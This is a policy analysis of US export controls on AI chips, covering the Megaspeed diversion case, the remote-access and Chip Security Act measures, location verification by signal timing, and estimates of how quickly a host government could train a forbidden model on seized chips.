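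The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an unusual joint statement about the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises the timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

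Singapore has also investigated the company. Its government confirmed in November that it had looked into "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, ABC News reported. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said later that month that investigations were continuing.

Nobody has publicly established that a diversion took place. According to a report from Taiwan, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the joint statement announced no charges and gave no number of chips or sum of money. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

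Press figures for the quantities differ and may measure different things. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly sent to China. A headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. If each chip cost $60,000 including its share of the server, $7 billion would buy about 117,000 chips. That would be enough to matter for China's breakout time, but the estimate is extremely uncertain because the sales figures could include chips that stayed in Malaysia as well as chips that went to China.

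On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. Six of them, in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, are affiliated with Megaspeed. The seventh is Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. All seven now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

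BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion occurred. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights, Bot Mutiny reports. The listing rule does not name Apex's parent, and the company's name does not suggest Alibaba. An operator that checked only the name and the Singapore address would have learned very little about who owned it.

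The US record on detection and response time was mixed. Officials noticed something suspicious in 2024, though the date of any first breach is unknown. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, six to eighteen months after the investigation began. The Entity List designation, which binds all suppliers, came another 17 months later. During those 17 months, a different seller could have supplied Megaspeed without breaking the listing rules, and the chips already in its data centres kept working.

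Officials disagree about the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict the exports. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid damaging relations with China. 黃 also relays a New York Times report that Commerce halted its own inquiry in 2025 after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators, citing approval from senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials denied that those senior officials had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. If a trade negotiation can postpone a response by a year, faster detection alone won't keep the total time below a rival's breakout time.

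The new rule would have required a licence for Megaspeed's large rentals to Chinese companies and for chip shipments to its data centres in Malaysia. It would not have shown whether somebody later removed a server. Detecting a removal depends on physical inspections and on location verification, which is technical proof that a chip is where its owner says it is.

### Objections to the rule

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States imposed the controls unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The United States may punish a host country for tolerating Chinese tenants, while China may object if the country excludes them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, defended the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important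 step towards keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands".

Another objection is that BIS did not write the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted it and directed the agency to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The other departments may have wanted to act faster than Commerce, but BIS has to issue the licences and interpret the rule's terms.

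The government also didn't ask for public comments before the rule took effect, as it usually would. Johnson notes that agencies often use interim final rules in emergencies, and that Commerce relied on a 2018 export-control law that lets it act without prior notice. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to rent more computing power and sign long contracts. But the problem was already years old by November 2026, so the government was partly responsible for the emergency. BIS can still amend the rule in response to comments, but the comment period closes about a month before existing operators need their licences.

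The legal objection is more serious. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators had reason to rely on the agency's opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. This is convincing for new shipments, because governments routinely attach conditions to the use of exported goods. But applying the argument to a chip that reached Malaysia legally three years ago requires treating a new cloud customer as a new end user of the hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the old view that renting out computing power is not an export.

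### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could extend US export controls to remote access by law. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to do this in 2025, the Remote Access Security Act. He argued that controlling only physical exports lets China "access our tech through the cloud".

The bill had passed the House but was not yet law when ABC News reported on it in mid-November 2026. Senators were considering other measures, including congressional review of licences for advanced chips sold to China and a requirement for Commerce to track AI chips. If the Senate does not pass Lawler's bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

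A statute would give BIS clear authority over the rental itself, so the agency would no longer have to argue that a new tenant amounts to a new transfer of the chip. A statute would also be harder to undo than a rule. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule with an announcement four months after issuing it, and a future administration could suspend the remote-access rule just as quickly. An operator deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease with a Chinese tenant has to consider that possibility, as does any rival government hoping to outlast the rule.

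## Checking that the chips stay in place and are used as agreed

The remote-access rule restricts who may rent hosted chips, but it doesn't prevent servers from being physically removed from the site. An inspector has to find out whether all the chips are there, whether they are the ones the seller shipped, and what they are computing. Inspectors can get a definite answer to the first question by counting the chips, though this is slow. Working out what the chips are computing is difficult even for the company that runs them.

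Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang had earlier said there was no evidence of any diversion, a claim that a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in June contrasted with several recent indictments. Epoch AI has collected cases totalling about 157,000 smuggled chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, though some chips may appear more than once in its evidence. The cases range from a college student with six chips to a single deal for 4,800. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation since 2024, helped divert AI technology to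 China. The company denies wrongdoing.

### Counting the chips

The basic check is an inventory of serial numbers. The seller records which chips it shipped and where, the operator keeps a register of each chip's location, and the inspector compares both lists with the chips in the data hall. BIS posts export control officers abroad, including one in the UAE, and Nvidia visits customers' sites after delivery.

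Nobody will read 35,000 labels in one visit, but a random sample is enough to catch a large theft. If a share m of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random from the shipping records, the chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − m)^n

| Chips missing from a site of 35,000 | Share missing | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
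| 5,000 | 14 percent | 20 |
| 350 | 1 percent | 300 |
| 35 | 0.1 percent | 3,000 |

An inspector could detect the loss of a useful training cluster in an afternoon, but detecting the loss of 35 chips would take days of walking between racks. Losing 35 chips would hardly change anyone's breakout time, but losing that many at each of a hundred sites would change it significantly. The calculation assumes that the operator learns which chips will be checked only after the inspector arrives, and that each chip carries its own label.

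The timing of visits matters as much as the size of the sample. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an operator can hide violations before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument is sound. If auditors visit every January, a thief who acts in February has eleven months before the next visit. If they visit at random, once a year on average, the expected wait is a year whenever the thief acts, so the thief gains nothing by timing the theft. To detect theft quickly, the supplier still needs more frequent visits or a check that works between them.

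No public source seems to compare the number of inspectors with the number of hosted sites. As a rough estimate, if each visit takes a two-person team one week, including travel and paperwork, the team could make about 45 visits a year, enough to see eleven sites every quarter. That would cover the large Gulf campuses as planned in 2025. Quarterly visits would be much harder to keep up if the UAE spreads its chips over many small hardened sites, or if the team also has to cover hundreds of ordinary data centres in Southeast Asia.

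Seals and cameras can help inspectors check that chips stay in place. A broken seal on a rack shows that someone has opened it, but technicians often open racks to replace faulty parts, so most broken seals would have innocent explanations. The inspector would need a repair record for each one. A camera at the loading dock is probably more useful, because few chips have reason to pass through there. The operator must not be able to edit the pictures before they reach the inspector.

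Power use gives a cruder check. At Just Security's figure of 100 megawatts for 35,000 GB300s, removing 350 chips lowers demand by 1 megawatt, which is easily hidden by normal changes in workload. Removing 5,000 lowers it by 14 megawatts, which should prompt an investigation. Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and trucks, but not what is in the racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

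### Proving that it is the same chip

Attestation is better proof of a chip's identity than a label, because a thief can move a label from a working chip to a dead one. In attestation, the chip signs a statement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.

Nvidia describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. The customer installs a small program on each server to collect measurements of the chip's configuration. The chip signs these measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A remote Nvidia service then compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

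A passed attestation check shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware (its built-in software) responded that day, but not that the chip was in Abu Dhabi. The service supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so H100s and H200s can appear in the inventory, but the service can't verify their identity. This is probably a limit of the product rather than the hardware, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of signed location checks on H100s. The gap matters little for G42 and Humain, whose November 2025 licences were for Blackwell chips, but it matters more for older data centres in Malaysia.

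### Measuring distance by signal delay

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* noted that export officials had no reliable way to learn where chips ended up. It judged that the most promising remedy was to time signals between the chip and a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server. The server sends the chip a request over the internet, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

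Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and every router on the way adds delay. (Radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a very cautious inspector would allow 1,500 km for the same 10 milliseconds.) A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is inside the circle, but a slow one proves almost nothing about where it is. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than the speed of light allows.

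Suppose the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur and the operator must answer within 10 milliseconds. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 km away, could not pass, because a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. But a chip moved to Singapore, about 300 km away, would pass easily. The same limit is far too loose in the Gulf, where a 1,000 km circle around Abu Dhabi includes Riyadh, Doha and much of southern Iran. Inspectors there would need a limit of perhaps 2 milliseconds, and servers in several places so that the circles overlap in a small area.

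A tighter limit produces more false alarms. An honest operator with a congested connection might take 4 milliseconds to answer from across town. The server can reduce this problem by sending many requests and keeping the fastest reply, because congestion only ever adds delay. It can't do much about chips that are switched off or under repair. If one in a thousand of an honest operator's chips fails to answer on a given day, a site with 35,000 chips produces 35 false alarms daily. Raising an alarm only after a chip has failed to answer for a week would remove most of them, but detection would take another week.

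The accuracy figures for location verification come mostly from people who want the technology adopted or have doubts about it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a legal requirement, gives a median error of about 60 miles, equivalent to one millisecond of unexplained delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably show that someone had trucked chips from a commercial campus to a nearby military site, which is the move that matters most if the host itself is cheating.

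Specialists worry that checks will miss cases in which something else replies in place of the chip. Signed replies make this much harder, but Voltgrid News reports a warning that an attacker with enough resources could fake an approved location. A state might manage this, though a smuggler with forty servers probably couldn't, so the method protects better against diversion than against a host that decides to break its own promises.

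Cost is not a serious obstacle to location verification. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia introduced its location-tracking tool in 2025 as software customers could choose to install, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Because installation was optional, a smuggler would not have installed it. The software times signals between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and TechRound reports Nvidia's assurance that it can't use the software to control a customer's machine.

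Nvidia's policy changed on 30 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The tool is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips. A sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the firm would gladly adopt it if that helped customers get export approvals.

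Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to an operator that refuses, according to Voltgrid News. Customers are to use the data in BIS audits, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get it at other times. If BIS sees the data only at an audit, a daily check shortens Nvidia's detection time but not the government's.

Core42 and Humain both rent out computing power, so the requirement probably applies to them. It presumably doesn't apply to the Emirati armed forces, which do not rent out chips. The armed forces are also the buyers most likely to keep their machines off the internet, where a landmark server can't reach them.

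Nvidia also has a commercial conflict of interest, similar to Microsoft's in its audits of G42, because it loses a customer whenever its software exposes that customer's violations. However, it plans to appoint a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board, which would bring compliance closer to the top of the company.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring such checks. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips.

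The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in the same month, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but two and a half weeks after the interview the company made its tool a condition for foreign neoclouds, which rather supports Foster's account.

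By 9 December 2026 the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The package also contains two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, including language on Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad.

The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, gives the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. If the final law keeps that deadline, the requirement could come as late as December 2027. It would apply to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it probably wouldn't cover those already running in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh until they next changed hands.

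The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several mechanisms, any one of which would be enough: periodic on-site audits or inventories, certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips, signal timing through landmark servers, and other methods that the secretary approves. This range is broader than the public debate about tracking suggests. Audits make sense for a site without an internet connection. Certification would suit Microsoft or OpenAI. It might one day suit G42, which would have another reason to become an American company if that let it certify its own chips.

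The bill covers the location of chips but not their use. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The clause addresses Nvidia's main public objection, but it also means that a supplier who learned of a seizure within the hour would have no technical way to stop the machines.

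### What the chips are computing

A chip can stay in its rack and still be used in ways the agreement forbids. How much of this use others can detect depends on what access they have.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the building | Power, heat, deliveries, visitors, total network traffic | Which model is running, and for whom |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account, the chips each job uses, how long it runs, how busy the chips are | Code, data and weights, if the customer encrypts them or rents whole machines |
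| Outside inspector | Records from the operator and provider, plus readings from the inspector's own instruments | Anything the others leave out of their records |

The cloud provider can best see how the chips are used. It would notice a customer who books 20,000 linked chips for three months, even without reading the customer's code. But in a host country's own data centre, the operator and the cloud provider may both answer to the host government, in which case the inspector depends on records from the party under suspicion.

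Monitoring software narrows this gap only a little. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how busy each chip is, how much power it uses and the traffic on its links to neighbouring chips, which together give some indication of the work it is doing. But NVIDIA describes signatures only for the chip's identity and firmware, not for these readings. An operator with full control of the server could presumably alter the readings.

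Unlike a chip count, readings of how chips are used can be ambiguous even when no one has tampered with them, because training a model and serving it to users both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers on the same hardware. In a classic training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the model's weights in step, so power use and network traffic rise and fall in a regular rhythm for weeks. Chips that serve users work in smaller groups, send their answers out of the building and are usually busier during the day than at night.

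Newer methods make training harder to distinguish from serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the chips spend their time generating text, as they would for a paying customer. Producing artificial training data also looks like serving users, except that nobody outside receives the answers. If a treaty restricted what a model could do instead of how it was made, an inspector would have to know which model was running, which they couldn't determine with a power meter.

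### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for this problem, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that the declared work is what the operator claims, and that no undeclared work is taking place in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent ways to do this, any of which could in principle catch a violation if fully built.

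The first method uses security features inside the chip to keep a trustworthy log of what it ran. This would give the clearest view of how the chips are used, but both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, and some existing chips might need replacing. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is working on it, protects an American tenant's model weights from an Emirati operator, but it also hides the work from the inspector unless the same feature produces a log.

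The next layer is network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips. They would record the traffic and compare it with the declared job. Inspectors could add simple versions to existing machines, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

Another check combines power sensors with repeat calculations. The operator saves copies of its model at intervals during a run. The inspector picks one interval, repeats it on a small secure cluster with the same code and data, and checks that the result matches. The sensors provide an estimate of how much computing the whole site did. If the declared jobs account for only 80 percent of it, the operator has to explain the rest.

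The required accuracy of this accounting depends on the size of the site. In a hypothetical example, a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, an operator hides such a run within the inspector's margin of error, and the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Inspector's margin of error | Time to hide the run among 126,000 H100-equivalents (G42's licence of November 2025) | Time to hide it among 2.02 million (all of Stargate UAE) |
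|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 116 days | 7 days |
| 5 percent | 1.3 years | 29 days |
| 1 percent | 6.4 years | 145 days |

Although a gigawatt campus is easier to find than a small data centre, its chips are much harder to account for, because 5 percent of them is enough for a 100,000-chip cluster. A margin of error that is adequate at the small site would therefore be too large at the campus.

The last three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies. These need no new technology and could start soon, but nobody knows how well they work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are.

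A forbidden run is more likely to leak when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5 percent chance per month of telling someone outside, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one talks is 63 percent a month, and the average wait is under two months. If 20 people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and the average wait is about ten months. Real colleagues don't decide independently, though, and a team of engineers picked for loyalty, in a country where leaking is dangerous, could stay silent much longer.

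Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the devices have never been built or tested against a determined opponent, and that evaders could probably get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. So for now, verifying what hosted chips compute depends mainly on human sources and on foreign companies being present at the site.

### How long each breach would go unnoticed

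The detection times below are rough estimates and depend on who runs the site. They assume the same 35,000-chip site as above and, for the last group, a ban on training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

| Breach | Checks in place | Estimated detection time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes 350 chips | Random visits, once a year on average | About a year | Average wait, with a 95 percent chance of noticing at each visit |
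| Someone removes 350 chips | Random visits, once a quarter on average | About three months | The same |
| Someone removes 350 chips | Daily signed location checks, with results sent to the supplier | One to three weeks | About a week of silence, then a visit to rule out faults |
| The host seizes the site | Foreign staff and tenants at work | Hours to two days | Staff lose access and services stop |
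| The host seizes the site | The same, but during a war or a long power cut | Days to weeks | Silence has an innocent explanation |
| A tenant trains a forbidden model | An independent cloud provider | Days to weeks | The provider sees a large, long booking and has to investigate |
| The host trains a forbidden model on its own chips | Occasional visits and location checks | Two to ten months, possibly longer | The whistleblower calculation, for 20 to 200 people |
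| The host trains a forbidden model on its own chips | Working network taps and power accounting | Days to weeks | Hypothetical, because the technology is not ready |

The estimate for daily location checks is the most likely to improve soon, since Nvidia has the software and Congress may require something like it. It is also the easiest to overrate, because the checks would not detect a host that left every chip in place but had its own engineers run jobs outside the agreement.

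The seizure estimate is less reassuring in wartime. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline for months when Just Security wrote about them in August 2026. If soldiers had taken some of those chips during the strikes, Amazon could not have inferred it from the lost connection, because it already expected the servers to be offline. An inspector might have had to wait for the fighting to stop before counting the remaining chips.

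## Estimating the host's breakout time

The estimate below considers a government that decides to take over the American AI chips on its territory and train a model that a treaty forbids. No such treaty exists, so the estimate assumes one that bans training runs above 10^26 operations or, in a looser version, above 10^27. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the length of breakout time as an open research question. The figures here are illustrative and depend on the stated assumptions, and they are not forecasts for the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

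Hosting matters only to the extent that it changes the country's breakout time, so the estimate starts with how long breakout would take if the country had no American chips.

### What the host could get from Huawei

A common argument for exporting chips is that if the United States refuses a country, that country will turn to China. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that China's progress in chips and cloud services may end the opportunity for American partnerships in the Gulf before US institutions can act.

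Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, doesn't make enough of them for this to work on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million. Much of Huawei's output also depends on stockpiled foreign memory that should run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. CFR expects China's shortage of AI chips to get worse, so a large export order would compete with orders from Chinese AI companies.

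Huawei has sold few AI chips abroad. *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (Pixel Magazine, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes more than a year of failed attempts to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia. In August 2026 Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 chips on a twelve-month building schedule. This would be the first known export of its most advanced processors, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). The US State Department responded by organising a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Egypt soon announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026).

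Malaysia may be the first real exception. According to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C in September for a national AI project worth about $494 million. It had signed nothing, and the US government had warned in 2025 that using this chip anywhere could break US export rules.

The table estimates how such purchases would affect a run of 10^26 operations, assuming that the chips achieve 35 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

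| Purchase | Chips | Time to install | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's offer to Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips, treated as the newest type | 12 months, on Huawei's schedule | 9 years |
| Half of Malaysia's budget, at $20,000 a chip | About 12,000 Ascend 910Cs | Perhaps a year | 1 year |
| Equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | About 175,000 Ascend 950s | About 22 months, if Huawei could supply them | 38 days |

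The Malaysian example uses the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer Huawei chip, so the quantity is only a rough guess. The 22-month figure is the average time the UAE took to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war with Iran, according to Just Security. The war has almost certainly slowed construction.

Even these times are probably too short, because Huawei's software makes its chips hard to use. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. A host government with less experience would be unlikely to reach 35 percent of peak on its first attempt.

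A country without American chips would probably need two years or more to reach 10^26 operations. It could get there sooner by smuggling Nvidia chips or by renting computing power abroad under a false description, but neither would be a breakout with Huawei's help.

The claim that a host refused American chips will buy Chinese ones instead is therefore mostly wrong for large training clusters today. To match 500,000 GB300s, Huawei would have to supply about 2.5 million Ascend 950s, well above its entire output this year. The claim is stronger for a government that mainly wants to run models for its ministries, which might take only a few thousand chips. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model can answer users, and by Epoch AI's rough prices, Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers as much of it per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A few thousand Huawei chips might also be enough to make Washington improve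 its offer.

The claim could also become more accurate over time. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. Matching 35,000 GB300s would then take less than 1 percent of Huawei's output that year.

### How long a training run would take on seized chips

With American chips already in place, the host doesn't need to buy chips or do most of the construction. Nvidia lists the 16-bit speed of its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, as 360 × 10^15 operations a second "with sparsity". This figure assumes the chips skip zeros, a shortcut that ordinary training rarely uses. Without it, the speed is half as high, or 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip.

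At 35 percent of that peak, a chip performs 8.75 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The percentage is an assumption, set a little below the 40 percent used earlier to allow for an unfamiliar system. For 35,000 chips, the calculation is:

10^26 / (35,000 × 8.75 × 10^14) = 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days

| Chips | Where the number comes from | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations | 5 × 10^27 operations |
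|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | Licence for G42 or Humain, November 2025 | 38 days | 378 days | 5.2 years |
| 100,000 | G42's reported annual share of the UAE quota | 13 days | 132 days | 1.8 years |
| 500,000 | The whole reported quota for one year | 2.6 days | 26 days | 132 days |

A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s in this estimate, not the 3.6 used earlier to compare quotas. The higher ratio probably reflects the chip's speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which helps more with running models than with training them.

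The lower limit, 10^26 operations, is no longer close to the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, the first model above it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and about 30 models should have passed it by the start of 2027. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used five times the limit. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations, the figure in the last column of the table.

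A host with 35,000 chips could therefore match the size of an early-2025 model in weeks, but would need years to match a current one. Comparing models by size understates the risk, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. A 10^26 run in 2027 should produce a better model than Grok 3 if the people running it know what the leading companies have learned since.

As far as outsiders can tell, hosts also have far fewer chips than the table assumes. The 400 to 500 Nvidia chips that Humain's cloud probably had in September 2026 would take about eight years to complete the smaller run.

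### Efficiency, experiments and power

The 38-day estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, mostly because the formula describes one successful run by people who already know how to do it.

| Change to the 35,000-chip case | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| None | 38 days |
| Training on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 19 days |
| 20 percent of peak speed instead of 35 percent | 66 days |
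| Only half the chips can work together | 76 days |
| Experiments and failed attempts use twice as much computation as the final run | 113 days |
| All three handicaps at once, on 16-bit numbers | 13 months |

Estimates of breakout time can easily overlook the computation needed for experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller, because it used so much for research. A host could skip some of this work by copying published methods, but it would have to test them on its own system, and the best methods may not be public.

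The host's expertise also affects how capable a model it gets from 10^26 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that people did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. Some suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. A government with no experience of frontier training could lag much further behind, and could end up with a mediocre model even after a run that clearly broke the treaty.

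The UAE is particularly vulnerable to losing staff. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel. Many of the others could presumably leave if their employer were sanctioned, though a government willing to seize a data centre might also stop them from leaving.

The network matters most if the host moves the chips. Inside a GB300 rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only about 100 to chips in other racks. A 35,000-chip cluster has 486 racks, so the slower network between them has to be well designed. The host can use this network if it leaves the racks in place, but has to rebuild it if it moves them to a military base.

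In the largest case, power limits how many of the 500,000 chips the host could run. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a maximum of 1,400 watts per chip, so 35,000 chips draw up to 49 megawatts before counting other processors, network equipment and cooling. Just Security puts a complete site of this size at 100 megawatts, and at that rate 500,000 chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts. The 200 megawatts finished in Abu Dhabi could run only about 70,000 chips, which would need 19 days for the smaller run. Having the other 430,000 chips would not shorten that time without more power.

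Even with all three handicaps, 500,000 working chips would finish the smaller run in four weeks.

### What the supplier and the seller could cut off

A seizure would probably end American deliveries within days, although the installed chips would keep running. Nvidia stopped shipments to a whole region in November 2026, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

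| What the host would face | Does it exist today? | Effect on the host |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips or spare parts | Yes | Small in the first weeks, serious after a year or more |
| No help from the manufacturer | Yes, where the host relies on a support contract | Slower repairs |
| No software updates | Yes | Small at first, because the old version keeps working |
| Foreign engineers leave or refuse to work | Yes, at sites that employ them | Weeks or months of delay |
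| Chips stop when their licence runs out | Only as a proposal | Could stop a run before it finishes |
| A remote off switch | Nvidia denies that its location software can control a customer's machine | None, unless the chips contain an undisclosed switch |

Nvidia sells its own GB300 system with three years of hardware and software support and cluster management software. Losing this support would hurt most during the first weeks, when the new operators have to work out why a rack has failed or a run has slowed down. An experienced local team could handle much of this troubleshooting without help.

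Spare parts matter over a longer period. If 1 percent of the chips failed each month and nobody could replace them, the host would still have 89 percent after a year, and could take working parts from the broken racks. Losses at that rate would barely affect a run of 38 days. Failed cooling pumps or network switches might cause more trouble, since each can stop many chips at once, but the host may be able to buy replacements elsewhere.

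So existing measures would mostly punish the host after the run. Stopping the run would require the supplier to control chips it can no longer reach.

Offline licensing is the proposal that comes closest. A chip's firmware accepts work only while it has a valid licence signed by the supplier or another trusted party. The operator can load the licence from a file, so the chips need no internet connection. If the host seizes the site, the supplier stops signing licences. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a design for offline licensing and another for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", security hardware that could enforce agreed rules on what the chips compute.

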